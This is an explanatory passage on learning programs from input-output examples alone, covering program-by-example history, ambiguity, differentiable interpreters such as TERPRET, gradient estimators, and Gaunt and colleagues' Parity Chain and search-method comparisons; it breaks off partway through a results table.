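# Learning programs from input-output examples without labels on intermediate steps

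## What it means to learn a program from examples

Program induction is the task of finding a program, or a model that behaves like one, from examples of its inputs and outputs. A user might type "jan" next to "January" and "feb" next to "February", and the learner must then produce "apr" for "April". Computer scientists have worked on the problem since about 1970. Researchers from programming languages tend to search systematically through possible programs, while those from machine learning tend to adjust a model's numerical parameters little by little until the outputs are right. Both groups work from examples that give only the input and output of a computation. The examples omit the program's intermediate states, which are the values it holds while it runs, such as a running total or the content of a register.

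### The task

Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, give a compact formal version. An unknown program p generates a set of pairs

S = {(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ)}, where yᵢ = p(xᵢ).

The learner receives a set S of input-output pairs from a program p, along with a new input x, and must predict p(x). It sees only p's outputs, not p itself. The definition requires a new input because a lookup table could reproduce every pair in S without being able to predict p(x). When a few pairs from a user are the entire specification, the task is called programming by example.

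A learner can respond with source code for p or with just the output p(x). *RobustFill* (Devlin, Uesato and colleagues, 2017) built a neural network of each kind for the same spreadsheet tasks. For the months above, the first kind writes a short program that takes characters one to three and puts them in lower case. Software can run that program on the given pairs and discard it if any output is wrong, though a program that fits every given pair can still fail on the next. The second kind emits the output string character by character. Any rule it follows exists only in its internal numbers, so there is no program to check. *RobustFill* gave both networks four example pairs and six further inputs per task, and gave credit only if all six answers were exactly right.

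In *TERPRET*, Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues (2016) argue for representing learned programs as source code. People can understand a program inside a network only by looking at how it runs on particular inputs. Source code can also contain an explicit loop, and a correct loop works on a list of any length, whereas networks that process a sequence item by item can perform poorly on sequences longer than those they were trained on.

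Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Devlin and colleagues reserve "induction" for the network with the hidden program and use "synthesis" for the one that writes code. *The Shape of a Program* (Ghanem and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses "program induction" for learning from records of a program's steps, which is nearly the opposite of learning from input-output pairs alone. Below, "program induction" covers both readable and hidden programs, learned from input-output pairs unless otherwise stated.

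Systems also differ in whether they learn from many programs or one at a time. Macfarlane and colleagues train a single model on many programs, drawn at random from a distribution, and then test it on programs that were not in the training set. Other systems fit new parameters for each program, using only that program's examples. A system of the first kind can apply what it learned from earlier tasks to a handful of new pairs, while the others have only the pairs and whatever their designers built in.

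### From LISP to Excel

The first automatic programming systems did not use examples. In 1969, Waldinger and Lee used a theorem prover to construct LISP programs from a formal specification, a logical statement of how the output must relate to the input. Such a statement is often as complex as the program itself. *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis* (2018) cites this difficulty as the reason for the turn to examples, which began with Amarel in 1970.

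Some early systems inferred a program from a single input-output pair. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw et al., 1975) describes one that did this for certain recursive LISP functions. *Synthesis of LISP Functions from Examples* (Hardy, 1975) presents another, which inferred the function "obviously" intended by the pair. The quotation marks are Hardy's, an acknowledgment that one pair does not by itself determine a function.

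*A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (Summers, 1977) turned the craft of building programs from examples into a systematic method. Its system, THESYS, first works out a specific computation for each example, then the conditions that decide which computation applies, and then a recurrence relation that links the computations. Suppose the examples map (A) to A, (A B) to B and (A B C) to C. The first computation takes the head of the list, the second drops one item and then takes the head, and the third drops two items and then takes the head. Each computation after the first drops one item and then applies the previous computation, and this recurrence defines a recursive program that returns the last item of a list.

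The best-known descendant of this work is in Microsoft Excel. Gulwani studied spreadsheet help forums and found that people who needed a small text-processing program mostly described it to the experts there by giving examples. In *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011), he set out to automate the experts' job. He designed a small language of substrings, concatenations, conditions and loops, restricted enough to search quickly. For each input-output pair, the algorithm builds a compact representation of all the programs in this language that produce the output from the input. It then intersects these sets to find the programs that fit every pair. A round of interaction took less than a tenth of a second on average. According to Microsoft, the work has shipped in Excel since Office 2013 as part of the Flash Fill feature, which researchers usually write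 as FlashFill.

### How much the learner gets to see

Training data can include the steps of a computation as well as its input and output. A full execution trace records every step. *Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) includes one for the sum 96 + 125 = 221, done by the school method from right to left. The procedure ADD calls a procedure ADD1 for the rightmost column. ADD1 writes the digit 1, calls CARRY to note a 1 above the next column, and calls another procedure to shift all the pointers left. The same pattern repeats for the next column, and the last column needs no carry.

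A partial trace keeps only some of this. It typically lists the elementary operations, here the pointer movements and the written digits, but not which procedure called which. *Neural Program Lattices* (Li, Tarlow and colleagues, 2017) trained mostly on such lists because a computer can easily log a user's clicks, while a person has to annotate the purpose behind them.

With less supervision, the learner gets part of the program but no record of any run. Solar-Lezama (2012), in *Program sketching*, uses "sketch" to mean a partial program that expresses the programmer's strategy and leaves the low-level details to an automated procedure. For addition, a programmer could write the loop over the columns and leave open which digit to write and when to carry. In *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (2016), the gaps are trainable slots in a program written in Forth. The TERPRET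 system similarly lets a user fix some of a program's parameters and leave the others to be found.

The weakest form of supervision is input-output examples alone, such as (96, 125) → 221, with no columns or carries shown. Ranking the forms of supervision is a little artificial, because a trace describes one run in detail while a sketch constrains the program on all inputs, and a sketch that is mostly gaps leaves nearly as much open as no sketch at all. Even a learner given only examples has some help, because somebody has chosen the instructions from which it can build its program.

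Different authors use the phrase "weak supervision" for different amounts of supervision. Li and colleagues, and Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018) in *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, use it for a partial trace, which includes the elementary operations but not the call structure. Such a trace provides much more information than an input and an output. *Neural Programmer* (2015) applies the phrase to the result of running the correct program, and *Neural Symbolic Machines* (2016) applies it to a reward that depends on how well the system has accomplished the task. From here on, weak supervision means training on inputs and final outputs only, with no labels on intermediate states.

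### Why a few examples are never quite enough

The example (2, 2) → 4 fits both addition and multiplication. A second example, (2, 3) → 5, rules out multiplication, which would give 6, but programs other than addition still fit both examples. The table lists five candidate programs with their outputs on three inputs.

| Candidate program | (2, 2) | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 4 | 5 | 3 |
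| x × y | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| x to the power y | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 × y | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 + y | 4 | 5 | 4 |

After the example (2, 3) → 5, the program "2 + y", which ignores the first input, still fits. The pair (1, 2) → 3 alone would have ruled out every candidate except addition. A larger language would contain more programs that fit the examples, and if the language can express lookup tables, no finite set of examples is enough to single out one program. The review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025) still calls ambiguity the main obstacle in programming by example.

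Gulwani describes a help-forum user who wanted to extract a phone-like number from lines of text. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing bracket, but failed on a line without a bracket. The second looked for the first hyphen and failed on a line with a hyphenated name. The third looked for three characters, a hyphen, three more characters, a hyphen and another four characters, which satisfied the user. The expert could also have required digits instead of arbitrary characters, or the prefix 865, which all the user's numbers shared. Those programs would behave differently on some inputs, but the user might never have noticed on that spreadsheet. How much ambiguity a learner has to remove therefore depends on the inputs its program will later receive.

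One remedy is to rank the surviving programs and return the best. *Spreadsheet Data Manipulation Using Examples*, a 2012 follow-up to Gulwani's paper, ranks expressions higher if they have fewer parts, and patterns higher if they match broader classes of characters, on the principle that the simpler explanation is usually right. Because the top-ranked program can still be wrong, the Excel prototypes also ran all the surviving programs on the remaining rows and highlighted any row where the programs' outputs differed, so that the user could check it.

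Another remedy is to pick better examples. Pu, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *Selecting Representative Examples for Program Synthesis*, start from a large pool of pairs and want a small subset that still pins the program down. Their rule is to add, at each step, the pair that is least predictable from those already chosen. If every program in the language is equally likely beforehand, the probability of a new pair is

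(number of programs that fit the chosen pairs and the new one) ÷ (number that fit the chosen pairs).

In the table, once (2, 2) → 4 is in the subset, the pair (2, 3) → 5 has probability 2/5 and (1, 2) → 3 has probability 1/5, so the rule selects (1, 2) → 3, the less probable pair. Counting programs is impractical for any serious language, so Pu and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the probability. In one of their illustrations, the task is to recover a drawing program from its picture. Each of the picture's 1,024 pixels is an example, and the method keeps about 15% of them.

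The standard alternative is counterexample-guided synthesis, in which a solver proposes a program that fits the current subset, a checker finds a pair on which the program fails, and the solver starts again with that pair added to the subset. For the same drawing, this method needed fewer examples but took more time overall, because the subset was less representative. Both methods require a large pool of correct pairs, which a spreadsheet user who has typed two rows doesn't have.

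A user may find it easier to answer a question than to supply another example. *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, Socrates, that presents multiple-choice questions about what the program should do. In the running example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photographs except her own, and she supplies one edited photograph. That photograph also fits the rules "blur everyone who isn't smiling", "blur everyone who isn't blonde" and "blur everyone except the leftmost person". Socrates describes an imaginary photograph in which Alice is blonde and smiling but not leftmost, a second person is smiling and leftmost but not blonde, and a third is blonde but neither smiling nor leftmost. Alice then chooses who should stay unblurred. The four rules give four different results, so if they are the only candidates, her answer identifies the right one.

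The general method is to choose a situation in which many candidate programs disagree and group the candidates by their behaviour in it, keeping the groups about equal in size so that any answer eliminates a large share. Barnaby and colleagues report that Socrates found the intended program in every one of their tasks, which covered table and JSON transformations, image editing and image search, while earlier interactive methods failed on up to 36% of the benchmarks. Users also answered its questions 38% more accurately than requests to label examples. The method assumes a finite list of candidates that includes the intended program, and producing that list is the hard part of program induction.

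### Gradient descent, softmax and cross-entropy

Machine learning usually adjusts numbers gradually instead of searching through candidates. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a loss is a single number that measures how wrong its outputs are on the training examples. Gradient descent repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and moves every weight a small step downhill. For example, suppose the loss is (w − 3)², with a single weight w. At w = 0 the slope is −6, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the next step reaches 1.08, and the steps shrink as w approaches 3. This loss has only one valley, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a worse one. If a loss has several valleys, the method may stop at a local optimum, a setting that no small change improves even though better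 settings exist. Gradient descent also needs a slope to follow, and the choice between ADD and MULTIPLY in a program doesn't provide one, because there are no intermediate instructions between them.

Softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the values are all positive and sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A small change in a score makes a small change in every probability, so gradient descent has a slope to follow. Networks that classify images commonly end in a softmax, with one score per class. The same formula can assign a probability to each instruction that might fill a line of a program.

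Cross-entropy is the usual loss for such probabilities. When the correct answer is known, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer. The loss is about 0.41 if the first of the three options above is correct, and about 2.41 if the third is. It is zero when the right answer has probability 1 and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses. When cross-entropy is combined with softmax, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is simply the probability the model assigned minus the probability it should have assigned. With the first option correct, the slopes are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, so a step that reduces the loss by moving against the slope raises the first score and lowers the other two.

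### When the inputs are pictures

Learning becomes harder when the inputs are images, because the symbols in them must be recognised before the program can compute with them. *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (Gaunt, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2016) poses a small version of this problem. Each input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. The output is the sum of the two digits in the top row, left column, bottom row or right column, depending on the task. The learner receives the grid and the sum, but no labels for the digits and no indication of which cells to add. It has to find a program that visits the right cells and adds their digits while also training a network to recognise handwriting, with one sum per grid as the only evidence for both. Even if the learner knew which cells to add, most sums would be ambiguous. A sum of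 9 fits ten ordered pairs of digits, and only sums of 0 and 18 determine both digits.

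## How an interpreter is made differentiable

An ordinary interpreter carries out a program's instructions exactly, one at a time. A differentiable interpreter runs a weighted blend of many programs at once, so its output changes smoothly with the weights and gradient descent can adjust them. An interpreter is made differentiable by relaxation, which replaces each choice among discrete options with continuous weights over those options. Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015) relaxed one particular machine this way in *Neural Random-Access Machines*. Gaunt and colleagues then generalised the method with TERPRET, a language for describing machines, from which software derives the relaxed versions.

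### The machine and its blanks

One of the machines described in TERPRET resembles a stripped-down processor. It has a few registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to M − 1, and a memory whose cells hold numbers from the same range. A program is a set of numbered blocks. Each block applies one instruction, such as ADD or READ, to the contents of two registers and writes the result to a register. It then jumps to one of two blocks, depending on whether a particular register holds zero. The instruction pointer holds the number of the current block. Execution starts at block 0 and ends at a stop block or after a fixed number of steps.

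Each unknown entry in a block, whether the instruction, a register or one of the two jump targets, gets its own list of scores, which a softmax turns into weights. Scoring each entry separately keeps the number of adjustable quantities small. Suppose that, on a simpler machine without jumps, each line contains one of ten instructions and one of four registers for each of the two arguments and the result. There are 10 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 640 possible lines but only 10 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 22 scores. Ten such lines allow about 10²⁸ programs, but gradient descent has only 220 scores to adjust.

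### Two rules for running a blend

Uncertainty about which instruction runs makes the number it writes uncertain too. Each register, memory cell and pointer therefore holds a marginal, a list with one probability for each value it might have. An input of 3 has probability 1 on the value 3. A register that might contain 2 or 6 holds a probability for each, rather than their average, 4. This matters when the number is a memory address, because cell 4 has nothing to do with cells 2 and 6.

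The first rule covers functions. If z = f(x, y), and μ stands for a marginal, then

μ_z(k) = Σ_{i,j} 1[k = f(i, j)] · μ_x(i) · μ_y(j).

The bracket equals 1 when f(i, j) is k and 0 otherwise, so the sum adds up the weights of all input pairs that produce k. Suppose x is 1 with probability 0.6 and 2 with probability 0.4, while y is 1 or 2 with equal probability. If f is addition, the output is 2 with probability 0.3, 3 with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and 4 with probability 0.2. f can be any function on whole numbers, because the brackets form a fixed table of zeros and ones and gradient descent differentiates only the sums and products around it.

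The second rule covers conditionals. If z takes the value of a when x is 0 and the value of b when x is 1, then

μ_z = μ_x(0) · μ_a + μ_x(1) · μ_b.

At a conditional, the interpreter runs both branches and mixes the results. An unknown instruction is also a conditional, which adds if the blank contains ADD and multiplies if it contains MULTIPLY. The interpreter handles the instruction pointer the same way. If the pointer has weight 0.7 on block 2 and 0.3 on block 3, the interpreter runs both blocks on the current registers and mixes the resulting registers 70 to 30. In *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters*, Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016) write a whole step of their machine as one sum over every pointer position, instruction and choice of registers. Each term is the state that one combination of choices would produce, multiplied by the probabilities of those choices.

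A differentiable interpreter runs more slowly than an ordinary one. Reading one memory cell normally takes a single lookup. When each of M cells holds a marginal distribution over M values, and the address is also a marginal distribution, the read takes on the order of M² operations, according to Kurach and colleagues.

### One training step by hand

At the end of a run, the output register holds a marginal, and the loss is the cross-entropy between that marginal and the correct answer. Over all the observed outputs o, with correct values y_o, it is

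L = −Σ_o ln μ_o(y_o).

The loss reaches zero when all the weight is on one program that fits the examples.

Suppose a program has one blank, which can be ADD or MULTIPLY, and should map (2, 3) to 5. Both options start with a score of 0, so the softmax gives each a weight of 0.5. ADD gives 5 and MULTIPLY gives 6, so the output register holds 5 or 6 with probability 0.5 each. The loss is the negative log of the probability of 5, which is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Only ADD gives the right answer, so its correct weight is 1 and MULTIPLY's is 0. The slope of the loss for each score is the option's current weight minus its correct weight, which is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for ADD and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for MULTIPLY. A gradient descent step with learning rate 1 moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, which raises ADD's weight to about 0.73 and lowers the loss to 0.31. A second step raises ADD's weight to 0.82, and a third to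 0.87.

If the example had been (2, 2) → 4, both instructions would have given 4. The output would have been certain whatever the weights, so the loss and its slopes would have been zero, and training would have left the blank at 50–50. When the examples are consistent with either instruction, the relaxed loss stays flat as weight shifts between them.

After training, discretization keeps the option with the largest weight in each blank, here ADD, and produces source code that an ordinary interpreter can run. This rounding changes little when the weights are already close to 0 or 1, but it can change a program's behaviour badly when they aren't. In Feser and colleagues' experiments, the number of runs that reached zero training loss was within 1% of the number whose discretized program was right on every training and test example.

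### What separate marginals lose

The function rule multiplies the marginals of x and y, which is correct only if the two are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose the program copies a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 into a and b. The copies always agree, so a XOR b, which is 1 only when its inputs differ, is always 0. But the interpreter keeps only the separate marginals of a and b, each 50–50. It therefore gives probability 0.25 to each of the four combinations of a and b, including the two that can't occur, so it gives the result 0 a probability of only 0.5, when it should be 1.

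More generally, if x is 1 with probability p, the weight on 0 is p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.82 at p = 0.9 and exactly 1 when p is 0 or 1. The error disappears when nothing is uncertain, so the relaxed interpreter agrees with the ordinary one on any single definite program. While x is uncertain, though, the loss penalises the uncertainty itself. In this example the output is right whatever x is, yet the loss is ln 2 at p = 0.5 and falls as p moves in either direction. Such distortions can produce local optima.

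Storing related variables in a joint table avoids this error. For the XOR, a joint table over x, a and b has eight entries, six of them zero, and gives the right answer. Gaunt and colleagues describe a range of such approximations, with joint tables over larger and larger parts of the computation. Separate marginals need the least storage, since K uncertain bits take only K probabilities, while a joint table over the same bits has 2^K entries. At the other extreme, a single table covers the entire computation, which amounts to trying every program.

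Searching every possible program is practical only for some tasks. Among the TERPRET benchmarks, there are about 10⁴ possible programs for inverting a string of bits on a Turing machine, 10¹⁴ for looking up an array element on the block machine, and 10³³ for looking up an element of a linked list. At a million programs per second, the first search would take a hundredth of a second, the second about three years, and the third far longer than the age of the universe. Gaunt and colleagues used the small end of this range and left the middle for future work.

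Even full enumeration still treats the choices for different blanks as independent, because the weights belong to separate blanks rather than whole programs. Suppose the input is 3, the output is 6, and the program has two blanks: an instruction, ADD or MULTIPLY, and a constant, 2 or 3. Both "add 3" and "multiply by 2" fit. No setting of the weights can give each of these programs half the probability. Equal weights on both blanks give them a quarter each, and give the same to "add 2" and "multiply by 3", which are wrong. The loss is zero at only two points, one for each correct program, where that program has all the probability.

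Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with logical rules. The networks typically assign separate probabilities to the symbols in an input, which treats the symbols as independent, and a rule then connects the symbols to the answer. Researchers disagree about how much this independence assumption matters. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) proved that common losses push such networks towards overconfidence, and that the best settings usually lie in many disconnected regions. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) replied in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* that this result depends on a non-standard version of the loss that omits negative examples. In their experiments, the assumption helped by avoiding a winner-take-all effect that appears when a label lists several acceptable answers instead of one.

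van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, then proved that under independence a model can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of symbols. The last two papers are compatible, since one is about whether training works and the other about what the trained model can express. The two-blank program above shows the limit on expression directly. A learner that must return one program in the end may lose little by committing to "add 3". But its weights will then give no sign that "multiply by 2" fitted equally well, which is what a user would need to know before supplying another example.

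### Sampling one option instead of blending them all

A learner can also draw one option at random, according to the weights, and run only that one. The natural goal is then to minimise the average loss over such draws. Computing the exact gradient of that average requires running every option, as *Beyond ReinMax* (Wang and Bui, 2026) notes, and there may be 10²⁸ options when each is a whole program. An estimator approximates the gradient from one run or a few. Its bias is the difference between its average and the true gradient, and its variance measures how widely individual estimates scatter around that average.

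The soft mixture described on the previous pages uses no random sampling, so its gradient has no variance on a fixed set of examples. In the ADD-or-MULTIPLY example the gradient is also unbiased, because the weight on 5 equals the probability that a randomly drawn program is right, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The gradient becomes biased when the interpreter loses correlations, as in the XOR example, where it is the exact gradient of the wrong loss.

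The score-function estimator, widely known as REINFORCE, runs one sampled program in an ordinary interpreter and needs no relaxation. It multiplies the reward by the slope of the log-probability of the option drawn. Suppose ADD and MULTIPLY again each have probability 0.5, ADD is the right operation, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Drawing ADD then gives an estimate of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the slope with respect to ADD's score, and drawing MULTIPLY gives 0. The estimator is unbiased because the average of these estimates, 0.25, is the true slope of the expected reward, although no single draw gives that value.

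*Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) attributes the method's slow convergence to this high variance. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward so far. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio and colleagues, 2013) proves for networks of random on-off units that this leaves the estimator unbiased, and derives the baseline that minimises the variance. In the two-option example, a baseline of 0.5 removes the variance entirely, because ADD now gives (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.25 and MULTIPLY gives (0 − 0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. A baseline helps little if only one program in 10¹⁴ is right, because nearly every draw then gets no reward, the average reward is also close to zero, and the learner has almost no information to learn from.

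Gumbel-softmax is a compromise between blending and sampling. It adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each option's weight. With this noise, picking the option with the largest total selects each option with probability proportional to its weight. Picking the largest has no useful gradient, so Jang and colleagues instead divide the totals by a temperature τ and apply a softmax. Suppose ADD and MULTIPLY have equal weights, and the noise added to ADD is 0.8 higher. At τ = 1 the sample is 69% ADD and 31% MULTIPLY, and at τ = 0.1 it is 99.97% ADD.

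The temperature trades bias against variance. At a low temperature, a sample is almost a definite program, so the bias is small. But its slope with respect to ADD's score is only about 0.003 in this case, and would be 2.5 if the two totals were tied. Estimates that are usually near zero and occasionally large have high variance. At τ = 1 the slope never exceeds 0.25, but the interpreter runs a blend again. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) explains that the gradient is unbiased for the loss of these softened samples but biased for the loss of definite ones. Jang and colleagues usually start at a high temperature and lower it during training, though not to zero.

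Straight-through estimators choose a single option in the forward pass but compute gradients as if they had used a soft mixture. Jang and colleagues combine this with Gumbel noise. The forward pass never blends options, which matters if a mixture of instructions has no sensible meaning in the program. The mismatch between the two passes makes the gradient biased, but its variance tends to be low, according to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (Paulus and colleagues, 2020). Wang and Bui measured both bias and variance on a model that compresses images into discrete codes. The plain straight-through estimate had a standard deviation of 2.7, against 7.4 for ReinMax, a 2023 refinement with less bias. Their own variants accept more bias than ReinMax to reduce the variance, and they train better models.

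Biased gradient estimators have often outperformed unbiased ones. When Jang and colleagues trained networks to complete the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, Gumbel-softmax reached a loss of 59.0, its straight-through version 59.7, and the unbiased score-function estimator 73.1. This ranking may not carry over to program induction, because a nearly correct image still has a low loss, while one wrong instruction can ruin a program's whole output.

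### Programs held in a neural controller

The first differentiable computers used a neural network, the controller, to choose every operation during the computation, instead of filling in blanks in a program. Any program the controller learned was spread across its weights.

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected such a controller to a table of memory rows. A read returns a weighted average of all the rows, and a write changes every row in proportion to its weight. This blending is cruder than a marginal because it averages the contents themselves, so rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) with equal weights read as (0.5, 0.5). Graves and colleagues trained the machine to copy sequences of up to 20 random items, then tested it on longer ones. It made very few mistakes at length 50, but at length 120 it duplicated one item, which pushed every later item out of place. From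 the pattern of reads and writes, they concluded that it had learned to store items in consecutive rows, return to the start and read them back. On a harder task that required several copies followed by an end marker, it failed to keep count after about ten repetitions.

The Neural GPU, introduced in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (Kaiser and Sutskever, 2015), has no separate memory. It writes the input into a grid of numbers and applies the same small set of local operations to the whole grid once for each input symbol. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 bits, the best models added and multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error in testing. Only a few of the 729 models trained for each task generalised that far.

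The perfect scores also came from random test numbers. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (Price, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2016) points out that a carry runs through k binary digits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so random tests almost never contain a carry longer than about 20 digits. The paper's models got more than 99% of long random additions right but often failed on long carries. One model that multiplied 100-digit decimal numbers almost perfectly could compute 2 × 2 but could fail when a long row of zeros preceded each 2. These models had learned a method that works on typical numbers, not the general algorithm. *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning* (Freivalds and Liepins, 2017) later made training far more dependable. All of its models had less than 1% error on inputs 100 times longer than those in training, but the models with the carry problem would also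 have met that standard on random numbers.

The Neural Random-Access Machine of Kurach and colleagues is the system most similar to TERPRET. Its registers hold marginals, and it has 14 fixed operations, such as READ, WRITE and ADD. At each step, a controller outputs softmax weights that connect registers to operations and operations to one another. The controller receives only the probability that each register holds zero, so it has to use the operations and can't solve the task on its own. On five easier tasks, such as reversing an array, the trained machines worked perfectly on arrays of up to 50 items, even after discretization. On four of the five harder tasks, discretization pushed the error rate to 70% or more. Even with the best settings found, only about 11% of random starts reached zero error.

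Kurach and colleagues inspected a trained machine that copies arrays and found that it used one set of connections in the first step and a second set in every later step, which amounts to a setup step followed by a loop. Gaunt and colleagues took this as a reason to write loops explicitly, using blocks with jumps, instead of having a network make the same choices repeatedly.

A fixed program should also need fewer examples than a network that can react differently to every state. Feser and colleagues tested this by training a simplified Neural Random-Access Machine to compute the length of a list of at most five items. They tuned its settings on 200 examples, then cut the training set in steps down to 10. Only one version ever succeeded with fewer than 50 examples. It had only the operations that a perfect solution uses, which left the controller 600 possible programs per step. Their best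 source-code interpreter learned the same task from five examples in 99% of runs.

Those figures are weaker evidence for source code than they appear, because the successful interpreter had built-in operations for going through a list. Feser and colleagues' plain assembly-style interpreter also stores its program as source code, but its loops must be built from jumps, and it never learned the task.

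## Why gradient descent gets stuck, and what step labels would change

Most training runs of the Neural Random-Access Machine from random starting points never reached zero error. Gaunt and colleagues built a tiny problem, the Parity Chain, to study why gradient descent so often fails to find programs. They also compared gradient descent with three other search methods on twelve programming tasks, and gradient descent solved the fewest. Labels on intermediate states can remove some of the obstacles, but someone has to provide them.

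### The Parity Chain

K bits, x₀ to x_{K−1}, are arranged in a ring. The learner is given only the value of x₀, which is 0, and the parity of each pair of neighbours, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It has to work out the other bits. Every parity is 0, so every bit must be 0. A person would solve this by going round the ring, inferring that x₁ equals x₀, then that x₂ equals x₁, and so on.

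Gradient descent works on a relaxed version, in which q_j is the current probability that x_j is 1. The probability that neighbours j and j+1 are equal is

P_j = q_j · q_{j+1} + (1 − q_j)(1 − q_{j+1}),

and the loss is −Σ ln P_j. Differentiating the loss gives the force that pushes bit j towards 0, which is the amount by which the loss falls as the score for 0 rises:

q_j (1 − q_j) · [ (1 − 2q_{j−1}) / P_{j−1} + (1 − 2q_{j+1}) / P_j ].

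Each neighbour contributes one term in the brackets. A neighbour below 0.5 pulls the bit towards 0, and one above 0.5 pulls it towards 1. Suppose the bit is at 0.5, with a settled 0 on its left and a settled 1 on its right. Both parities then have probability 0.5, so the two pulls cancel and the force is 0.25 × (1/0.5 − 1/0.5) = 0. The settled bits don't move either, because q_j (1 − q_j) is zero when q_j is 0 or 1.

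Gradient descent on a ring of eight bits can therefore stop at 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0, 0. The three 1s form an "island" with a half-decided bit at each end. Four of the eight parities have probability 0.5, so the loss is 4 ln 2 ≈ 2.77, while the correct answer has a loss of zero. Any choice of 0 or 1 for every second bit gives such an arrangement if each bit in between takes the value of its neighbours when they agree and ½ when they don't. Gaunt and colleagues count at least 2^((K−1)/2) of these arrangements for K bits, or about 10¹⁹ for 128 bits.

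Their proof shows only that the slope is zero, which doesn't guarantee a local optimum. An island with a single 1 is not a local optimum, because lowering that 1 to 0.9 and both of its neighbours to 0.45 reduces the loss from 2.77 to 2.75. Islands of two or more 1s, separated by at least two 0s, are local optima, and their number also grows exponentially with K.

An island can't shrink smoothly. Moving its left edge one place inwards means changing the bits (½, 1) to (0, ½). The parities involved contribute 1.39 to the loss both before and after the move, but at least 1.56 at some point during it. Gradient noise can carry the edge over this small barrier, but the loss is the same on both sides, so the island is as likely to grow as to shrink until it is nearly gone.

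Traps might not matter if random starts rarely led to them, so Gaunt and colleagues did 100 untuned runs at each length to check. They then tried 100 random settings of the learning rate and other heuristics, with ten runs for each setting. The table shows the share of runs that found the answer.

| | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 16 | K = 32 | K = 64 | K = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
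| Best setting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| Average over settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Gaunt and colleagues call the 80% success rate at K = 64 an anomaly. At that one setting, the random start hardly mattered, and the successful runs followed nearly identical paths. At K = 128, no setting worked, though the other search methods solve the problem easily.

### Twelve tasks, four search methods

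The Parity Chain was designed to make gradient descent fail, so it can't show how well the method works on ordinary programs. To test that, Gaunt and colleagues wrote three tasks for each of four machines: a Turing machine, Boolean circuits, the block machine described earlier, and an assembly language. The last two can express the same programs, but the assembly language favours straight-line code with few jumps. TERPRET keeps the description of a machine separate from the search, so all four search methods received the same problem and the same 5 to 16 examples.

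The first alternative to gradient descent was integer linear programming (ILP), which expresses the task as linear equations and inequalities over whole numbers. The second was an SMT solver, a kind of constraint solver that takes the interpreter as a long logical formula and searches for values of the blanks that make the formula true. The third was Sketch, a program synthesis system that treats the interpreter as a partly written program and the unknown source code as its gaps.

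These three methods each ran once per task, with a four-hour limit. Gradient descent ran 20 times without tuning, then 20 times at each of 120 random settings (2,400 runs). The slow linked-list tasks used fewer settings. The table shows gradient descent's success rates and the other methods' solution times in seconds. A dash means that no run succeeded or time ran out.

| Machine and task | Possible programs | Gradient descent, untuned | Gradient descent, best setting | ILP | SMT | Sketch |
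|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: invert bits | 10⁴ | 100% | 100% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Turing: prepend a zero | 10⁹ | 60% | 100% | 17.0 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Turing: subtract one | 10⁹ | 5% | 25% | 191.9 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Circuit: controlled shift | 10¹⁰ | – | – | 2.5 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Circuit: full adder | 10¹³ | – | – | 38 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Circuit: 2-bit adder | 10²² | – | – | 13,076.5 | 174.4 | 355.4 |
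| Block: array access | 10¹⁴ | 15% | 50% | 98.0 | 14.4 | 4.3 |
| Block: decrement | 10¹⁹ | – | 5% | – | – | 559.1 |
| Block: linked list | 10³³ | – | – | – | – | 5,493.0 |
| Assembly: array access | 10¹³ | 20% | 90% | 3.6 | 10.5 | 3.8 |
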